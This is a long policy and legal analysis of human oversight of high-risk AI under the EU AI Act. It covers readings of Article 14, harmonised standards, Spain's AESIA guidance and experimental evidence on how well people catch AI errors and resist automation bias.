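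The framework measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In the first, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In the second, they detect bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is "synergy", which at its fullest means that people and AI together perform better than either would alone. If caseworkers without AI would get 40 of the week's 1,000 claims wrong, and the AI alone would get 50 wrong, full synergy would mean fewer than 40 wrong decisions. Article 14 does not specify which of the three counts as effective.

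Fink doubts that checking accuracy is the best use of an overseer. According to Leiden University, she thinks people are not very good at double-checking algorithmic outputs but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. In the benefits office, a caseworker might phone claimants before refusing them, and might learn about a business expense missing from the file. The office would have to give caseworkers time for the call and the authority to act on what they heard.

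### The elements the sources share

The sources overlap enough to suggest a common minimum, but they do not all include the same elements. The last column of the table gives DLA Piper's account of what overseers need, which draws on a checklist the EDPS wrote for EU institutions. Of these sources, only the AI Act is law, while DLA Piper's account and the two academic frameworks are advice.

| Element | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Sterz and colleagues | *Keeping an Eye on AI* | DLA Piper |
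|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Required, with training | Not a separate condition, but makes effectiveness more likely | Required | Required |
| Information | Required for the system and its output; input not mentioned | Required, as epistemic access | Required, and the overseer must notice and interpret it | Required |
| Time | Not mentioned, unless it is part of "necessary support" | Not a separate condition; time pressure can undermine two of the four | Included among organisational factors | Required |
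| Authority | Required | Required in substance, as causal power | Required | Required |
| Independence | Not mentioned, except for separate checks of biometric matches | Not a separate condition; conflicting roles can distort intentions | Not required; one person may both use and oversee the system | Required |
| Means of stopping | Required where appropriate | Depends on the setting; an override may be enough | Some feasible intervention required, which may be a stop | Authority to suspend required |

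All four treat information and the power to change the result as essential. The involvement tests in UK and California data protection law require much the same. The Act's main omissions are time and independence. An inspector can easily find a missing override button, but a shortage of time may not appear in any description of the system. Cutting review time also saves a deployer more money than cutting any other element.

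The case for requiring independence is less clear. The caseworker who processes a claim may be the only person who knows it well enough to spot an error, and using a separate reviewer for every claim would cost much more. A minimum standard could instead require someone outside the claims team to examine a sample. Baum and Laux suggest a similar arrangement for overseers who also run the process.

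### Is it enough to be able to oversee?

Article 14 requires that overseers "are enabled" to do certain things, which is weaker than requiring them to succeed. If well-trained caseworkers read every file but still catch only 20 of the week's 50 errors, as in the earlier example, whether anyone has broken the Act depends on how one reads the article.

On one reading, Article 14 requires only that the overseer be able to override the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) takes this view and describes over-reliance as something the article anticipates but cannot prevent. This fits the wording and the role of the provider, which designs the system but does not manage the caseworkers. It would be strange for a provider to be in breach because an overseer in another organisation was tired. Baum and Laux also define an overseer by preparation and position, though they add that the purpose must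 be to reduce risks substantially.

A recent amendment to Article 4 of the Act offers some support. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that under the revised article, providers and deployers must help their staff understand AI but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. But the comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because lawmakers put no such disclaimer in Article 14 or Article 26. Deployers must still choose overseers who have the necessary competence, and a caseworker would not gain it from a training course they failed to understand.

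The other reading starts from the word "effectively". Sterz and colleagues take it to mean that Article 14(1) sets a minimum level of effectiveness for oversight measures. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, apply similar reasoning to the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. They expect some providers to treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy. In their view, providers bear some responsibility for whether overseers actually become aware, because requiring effective oversight would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. They argue that the article should require measures that make automation bias less likely.

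Article 14 places the duty to take those measures on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and the deployer controls their workload, training and selection. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the "necessary" competence and support in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, and the text does not settle it. They also object that the Act focuses too narrowly on awareness. Halving a caseworker's workload, for example, could reduce over-reliance without making the caseworker more aware of it.

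A duty to succeed would be hard to enforce. One wrongly signed claim does not prove automation bias, because the caseworker may have made an ordinary mistake. Re-running the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the working conditions and the timestamps of decisions.

The right answer may be in dispute. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from earlier research, a provider counts selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. But an overseer might reasonably doubt that a difference of one candidate shows unfairness. The overseer would also have to follow EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics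 than on context.

Pressure to reduce automation bias can also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage overseers to reject too many outputs, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error. Suppose prominent warnings raise the caseworkers' catch rate from 40% to 80%, but also lead them to change 4% of correct recommendations, up from none. They would then miss 10 errors a week instead of 30, but create 38 new ones. Wrong decisions would rise from 30 a week to 48, almost as many as the 50 the system would make without caseworkers.

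The ability reading fits the text better, provided that "enabled" means more than "informed". Laux and Ruschemeier's argument is strong against a provider that only prints a warning, but it doesn't establish that every failure to catch an error is a breach. In practice the two readings are closer than they seem, because the best evidence of an ability is how people perform over many cases. A caseworker who misses one error may still be able to catch others like it, but if the whole team misses 30 out of 50 errors every week, something in the system, the training or the workload is probably preventing them from doing better. On the ability reading, the provider or the office could still try to show that it was not responsible for the cause, whereas on the performance reading the poor result would be enough for a breach. Neither reading sets a minimum catch rate.

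Meeting the AI Act's requirements would not guarantee that the office complies with data protection law either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after SCHUFA, a decision can count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have fulfilled their oversight duties. This could happen if well-trained caseworkers were fully able to override the system but in practice let its recommendations determine the result.

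The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announce further guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. That guidance could favour one reading of Article 14, but only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

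## How do technical standards make the duty checkable?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but gives an inspector little to measure. The EU leaves such detail to technical standards. Under an approach dating from 1985, EU product laws state essential requirements, and standards bodies work out how products can meet them. For high-risk AI, the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) gave this job to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and replaced a request from 2023.

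### How a standard gains legal force

Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Suppose a clause reads "an override shall stay in force until an authorised person changes it". An inspector can enter an override and check it the next morning. If the system has restored the original recommendation overnight, it does not conform. If the clause said "should" instead, the same system could still conform.

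A European standard gains legal force when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Commission officials first assess whether the standard reflects the law. A system that meets a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. According to the Commission, each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses with the articles of the Act.

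Providers may ignore the standard, but they then lose this advantage. Suppose an authority suspects that caseworkers at the benefits office cannot really override the system. If the provider followed a cited oversight standard, the authority has to prove that the system breaks Article 14 anyway. If it did not, the provider has to show from its own technical documentation how the system meets the article. It could record which feature provides each of the five abilities in Article 14(4) and how it tested that feature, but the authority might still disagree with its choice of tests.

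Technical standards should be easier to check than the Act itself because of the European Commission's criteria for approving them. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests must be reproducible. When officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, they found that the level of technical detail was one of the main problems.

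Under another criterion, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. An oversight standard can therefore require software that shows the tax return beside the recommendation, but it can hardly require the benefits office to employ seven caseworkers. The Commission's request also leaves out the deployer's duties under Article 26. Even a good standard would therefore make the provider's duties much easier to check than the office's.

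### Who does the checking

For most purposes listed in Annex III, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires "internal control", in which providers assess their own systems. Other systems may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

| System | Who assesses it before it goes on the market |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III purposes, including benefits, recruitment and credit | The provider |
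| Annex III biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied cited standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Annex III biometric systems, if there are no such standards or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority, not a notified body, does the assessment.

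The provider of the benefits system therefore checks its own work. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, this involves internal checks and document reviews, verification of every requirement for high-risk systems, complete technical documentation, and quality management throughout the system's life. No outside assessor has to see the system before the office starts using it. An authority can ask for the documentation later, but until then the office relies on the provider's own assessment.

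A missing standard matters more for biometric systems because it removes the provider's choice. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, requires assessment by a notified body where neither harmonised standards nor "common specifications" exist. The Commission can write common specifications as a substitute, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has a similar rule for regulated products. Where a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can do so for a high-risk AI system only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. A gap in the oversight standards alone would rule out self-assessment.

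### Standards for the organisation

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a company governs, documents and controls the development of its AI. It does not cover human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the standard, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

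The citation supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, but not with Article 14. An auditor applying a quality management standard checks whether the company has a sound process for designing and testing its screens. The company could pass and still sell a system that hides the claim file from the caseworker, if the people following the process never asked what a caseworker needs to see.

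A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, counts for less under the Act. The Commission considered this standard for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because its overall objective and its understanding of "risk" differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company can therefore manage risk well under the standard without protecting the people its system makes recommendations about.

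ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight, but only as guidance. The German standards institute's listing, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (DIN, 2025), shows a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. An organisation can learn from guidance, but guidance consists mainly of recommendations and so contains few requirements that an organisation could fail to meet.

### The draft standard on human oversight

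The draft European standard prEN 18229-3:2026 would set requirements for oversight itself. Its drafters originally put oversight in the same standard as logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part. DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry, during which anyone could comment, closed on 7 October.

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and makes only the table of contents freely available, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what a provider must do about each or how well.

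The first edition may appear without changes that commenters asked for. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that if a draft does well enough in the enquiry to skip the formal vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. If a claimants' association commented in September that the draft ignored caseworkers' workload, any fix might have to wait for the second edition. The finished standard would give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission had assessed and cited it.

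Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, has also complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy of the process, arguing that rules with such legal weight need an open process and that large technology companies dominate the committee. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, confirms that ongoing projects are confidential. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. It accepts that a 2024 court ruling obliges it to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited.

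The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. As the Commission reads the ruling, the public has a right to see the text only once it is too late to influence that edition. The enquiry on the draft partly makes up for this, at least for people who know about it and can get the draft.

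### Is there time to intervene?

The draft makes oversight part of risk management. Its headings begin with identifying risk scenarios and setting a "reaction timeframe", then turn to choosing and documenting measures, to cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and to overload. A provider that worked through them would have to compare two lengths of time: how long it takes for a wrong output to cause harm, and how long a person needs to notice it, decide what to do and act. Oversight can prevent the harm only if

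time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time before harm.

A smart insulin pump, one of the invented cases in the guideline by AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, makes a good test. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from AESIA or the draft standard. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the AI to choose too large a dose, and the pump will deliver it in ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it. The system sends an alert, which the doctor takes three minutes to notice. Checking the blood values takes another four minutes and cancelling the dose takes one, so the doctor stops it two minutes before delivery.

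Now suppose that alerts for two patients arrive together. The doctor notices both after three minutes and spends five minutes on each, so the second dose can't be cancelled until thirteen minutes have passed, which is three minutes too late. The doctor can also miss the deadline with only one patient. If the doctor is on the phone and notices the alert after six minutes, the total is eleven. A provider that compared only the usual response time with the deadline would approve a design that fails when the doctor is busy.

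If people cannot be quick enough, the provider has to change the design. AESIA's version of the pump waits for a doctor to validate or adjust each dose, so a wrong dose does not go through just because the doctor is slow. Waiting can also delay a correct dose, which is dangerous for someone with diabetes, so the provider has to work out how long the patient can safely wait. The provider could also program a maximum dose that the pump never exceeds. This limit would work instantly, but it would not stop a lower dose that was still wrong for that patient.

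### Three kinds of measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the benefits office, these could be the monthly re-check of signed claims, the alert about conflicting income records, and a supervisor who watches the refusal rate throughout the day. The office's caseworker also approves every decision, but the draft's headings include no separate category for this, so it is unclear from them how the draft would classify the caseworker's signature.

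A review done after the decision still has a deadline if it is meant to prevent harm. Suppose a wrongly refused claimant can pay the rent for another 14 days. A monthly check may not reach the claim for 30 days. A weekly check would reach it within seven days, and if the office then needs two days to reopen the claim and three to pay it, the money arrives by day 12. Weekly checks help only the claimants whose cases are sampled.

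The draft has clauses on when a provider may rely on measures that depend on the deployer, and on "limitations on residual risk". The second heading suggests a limit on how much risk the provider can leave for the deployer to handle. If so, it could stop a provider from selling a system with a known weakness and just telling caseworkers to watch for it.

For remote biometric identification, the headings include technical measures to block unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. For example, the software could hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has entered theirs.

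### Buttons and bias

The draft has a clause for each of four functions: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. The exact definitions are in the paid text, but the terms' ordinary meanings suggest what an inspector could test.

| Function | In the benefits office | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The caseworker decides from the file and ignores the recommendation | Can the caseworker complete the claim without accepting or rejecting the recommendation? |
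| Override | The caseworker changes "refuse" to "grant" before the decision takes effect | Does the change still stand the next morning? |
| Reverse | The caseworker undoes a refusal that has already taken effect | Does the payment system change too, or only the screen? |
| Safe state | The caseworker stops the recommendations | Do unfinished claims wait for a person, or does the system refuse them? |

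These four checks are simple because they test the software rather than anyone's judgement. An inspector could complete them in a day and still not know whether the caseworkers ever notice a wrong recommendation.

The clause on testing for automation bias comes closer to that question and goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. But the draft covers both awareness and testing on a single page. That leaves little room for a detailed test, let alone a minimum catch rate, unless the draft refers to a method set out elsewhere.

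### Spain's concrete measures

AESIA's guideline is not binding, but it is free and describes specific measures. It came from a Spanish pilot in which companies worked with authorities on applying the Act. Besides the insulin pump, its examples include a system that recommends how much aid families should receive, which is similar to the benefits office example.

AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. In the aid example, a public official reviews each application and sets the final amount. AESIA is wary of letting the system act first and having people correct it later, because the effects on someone's rights may be hard to reverse. Whichever arrangement it chooses, the deployer needs a way to switch the system off immediately and a continuity plan.

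The system should also give different people different explanations. Officials need to know how accurate its predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. Families need to know why it turned them down and what would have to change for them to qualify. Staff should be trained and then assessed on what they learned, and in the pump example AESIA calls for particular attention whenever the provider releases a new version.

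AESIA wants the system to log what it proposed or did in every case and what the person finally did. An auditor could then see that caseworkers had changed, say, 30 of the week's 1,000 recommendations. But the auditor would need to know the right answers to tell whether those changes corrected errors or introduced them.

The provider builds a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the mismatch, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range, so the exercise tests correction as well as detection.

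AESIA would allow the forced-error mode only in test environments, with realistic data and cases, because a deliberate error in live work could become a real one. This protects families, but officials who know they are in a test may read more carefully than they do in ordinary work. The guideline lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare, including manuals for this mode. It does not say how many of the deliberate errors an official must catch, so an office whose staff missed most of them could still record the measure as complete.

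## How well do human overseers catch AI errors?

Laws that require human oversight assume that a prepared person will catch a useful share of an AI system's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and checked that assumption against research on how people work with algorithms. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, because they tend to follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones.

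Green argues that such policies also cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame for errors from the managers who chose the algorithms to the workers who operate them.

### Evidence from before 2025

Some of Green's evidence comes from real caseloads. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The police example is better evidence about catch rates because a face either matches or doesn't, while a judge may have reasons for detention that the score leaves out. Green also cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

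Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine experiments with different scoring, the analysis uses Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

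People working with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the people were better (g = 0.46). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

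On that reasoning, caseworkers at the benefits office could be useful overseers if they outperform the system. They would be less likely to help if the provider improved the system until it got only 10 of the week's 1,000 claims wrong. But results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace, and the experimental tasks may not resemble how organisations use AI.

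A 2023 experiment with knee scans is often cited as a warning about automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments on MRI scans were 87.2% accurate without AI and 96.4% accurate with it. Each clinician read the same 200 cases twice, two weeks apart. In 45.5% of the errors made with AI, the clinician had been right without it but accepted its wrong answer.

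That percentage is a share of only 290 errors in 8,000 AI-assisted readings. Automation bias accounted for 132 of them, while the AI corrected clinicians' errors 833 times. The published breakdown also allows a rough calculation of the catch rate. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those. Without AI they had been right in 77% of them, so seeing the AI's wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. They changed fewer than 1% of the AI's correct answers.

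If the caseworkers performed like these clinicians, they would miss about 17 of the week's 50 errors and introduce about 6 new ones. The office would make about 23 wrong decisions instead of 50, a worthwhile improvement. But the clinicians had some advantages. The researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes, and the screen displayed the AI's confidence. Even so, none of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

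Radiologists did much worse when an AI's suggestions were wrong in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures to ordinary practice because the researchers simulated the AI.

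### Overseeing a discriminatory system

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would stop an AI system from discriminating. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

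One group of 460 decided without AI. A second group of 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group of 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no apparent difference. Participants without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference but did not remove bias over nationality. The generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them and also shifted choices against Italians.

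Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. An overseer can reject many recommendations without reducing discrimination if the rejected recommendations aren't the discriminatory ones. The override rate alone therefore cannot prove either effective oversight or rubber-stamping.

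The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but its participants had little reason to prevent discrimination. Their pay depended on good predictions, and the generic AI predicted more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). An overseer whose job was to find discrimination might have done better. But many employers also reward staff for results, and participants in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

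### Experiments with current tools

Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial between June and August 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. All of them had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

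Physicians given only sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, against 76.1% for the second. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If it did as well as the first group on those three, and all the cases were equally hard, its leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time when the advice was flawed. Nobody had told the physicians to follow ChatGPT, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% chose to consult it.

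Overseers do better when the error is obvious. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed the automatic checks, or passed them despite a "silent" defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

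A benefits caseworker would probably notice a refusal that left the income field blank. A plausible but wrong figure is harder to spot, especially if the screen shows only the final recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the work as it happens.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a randomised trial of pathologists using AI to diagnose lung disease. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists could also have misdiagnosed some of the other 108 without being influenced by the AI, so the result is not a catch rate. It does show that specialists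 can work with a fairly accurate system without copying most of its mistakes.

The AI was wrong in about 2% of cases in that trial, 9% in the knee study, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the ChatGPT cases given to the second group. The studies differ too much in task, expertise and scoring to show whether people miss more errors when errors are rare, so they cannot be used to predict how caseworkers would cope with an error rate of 5%. Rarity might make people less careful, because each success makes checking seem less worthwhile. A regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the pathologists, who faced the rarest errors, appear to have suffered least from them.

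They also reveal little about routine work with a backlog. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and participants know they are being studied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

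### What raises the catch rate?

One of the more promising ideas is to have overseers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no such advantage in overall accuracy. Seventy US clinicians diagnosed written cases with an AI system designed for collaboration. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. The group that saw the AI's opinion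 first did better on final diagnoses and next steps.

These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. The AI in Everett's trial scored 87% alone, so deferring to it usually helped. An oversight standard concerns the cases where deferring does not help, which an average over all cases can hide. Among clinicians who assessed cases before consulting the AI, scores on final diagnoses and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted it.

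The trial's "human first" design also had a flaw. Clinicians entered their diagnoses before the AI gave its opinion, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the benefits office asked caseworkers to decide first, it would need to keep their answers from the system until the system had produced its own.

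Explanations have a poor record of helping overseers catch AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, a deliberately biased imaging AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss only to about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An explanation can even make a wrong answer more convincing. The Columbia researchers found that physicians who read a language model's explanation first were particularly likely to defer to it.

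Training helps somewhat, but Green cites research showing that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. The 2025 trial in Pakistan is consistent with this, but all the physicians in it had 20 hours of training, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

The evidence on workload is limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Overseers still need enough time to look at the evidence, and *Check the box!* found that how intensively people verified an AI's recommendations affected the quality of their hiring decisions. This supports a daily limit on claims, but it doesn't show whether the office should set that limit at thirty or sixty.

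Changing what the screen shows can also help. BrainFacts describes hiring research in which people did better when they saw each candidate's ratings on several factors than when they saw a single overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision made no difference. A benefits office might therefore gain more from showing income, savings and household size separately than from printing "you are accountable for this decision" above the signature box.

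Warnings about particular cases have stronger support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians that again used six cases with errors planted in three, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The traffic light would also help little if all the models made the same mistake, which may be more likely with natural errors than with planted ones.

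A provider could go further and hide recommendations that are likely to mislead. The knee study estimated that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but the estimate came from a simulation using existing answers, not a test on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding poor predictions helped when the human was better than the AI, but that showing every prediction was preferable when the AI was better.

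Most other remedies have been proposed more often than tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it examined generally recommended ways to reduce bias without assessing how well they worked.

### Should the law stop requiring human overseers?

One could argue that if people are poor at catching errors, the law should stop requiring them to try. Vaccaro and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since adding a person made decisions worse on average when the AI was better than the person. AI also tends to replace people at tasks it does better, so overseers must often check a system that outperforms them, as Green points out. On this argument, a mandate costs money, creates errors and reassures the public without good reason.

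Using another AI system to check the decisions would be cheaper, but AI overseers have their own weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models checking compliance tasks. When the work came with an elaborate record of the procedure behind it, susceptible models confidently rejected correct work, though the models did not miss more errors. Suppose an AI reviewer at the benefits office caught all 50 errors but rejected 10% of the 950 correct recommendations. If its verdict were final, the office would have replaced 50 wrong decisions with 95. If it only flagged claims for a caseworker, the office would have 145 files to read instead of 1,000.

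That division of labour looks better than either extreme, as long as someone also checks a sample of the claims the AI reviewer lets through. The test covered only tasks where the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. An AI reviewer might miss many more errors if it saw only a recommendation and not the tax return, like the caseworker.

Defenders of human oversight can also argue that poor results often reflect poor conditions. The knee study supports this, because its clinicians had been warned and could see the evidence, and they beat both the AI and their own unaided performance. But good conditions do not guarantee success. Flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, even though they had training, access to other resources and freedom to ignore it.

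Oversight may also serve purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein distinguishes improving performance from preserving human agency and identifying who is responsible. Goldenfein accepts that studies consistently find no improvement in performance, but criticises researchers for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. The overseer's role differs between organisations, so a failure in one arrangement doesn't show that another will fail.

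Accountability is a weaker defence against AI errors than it appears, because naming an overseer makes it easy to blame someone who may not have the power to prevent the next error. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green notes that the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such a system.

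The argument from contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is stronger. A claimant whose business expense was left out needs to reach someone who can consider it and change the result. That requires a person to handle challenges, but not necessarily to sign off on every claim. Review after a challenge can't replace checking beforehand because, as Green observes, many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and those who do ask have already been harmed.

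Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply abandoning human oversight and relying on the algorithm. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would be more demanding than most current mandates, because an agency without evidence could not use the algorithm even to inform its staff's decisions.

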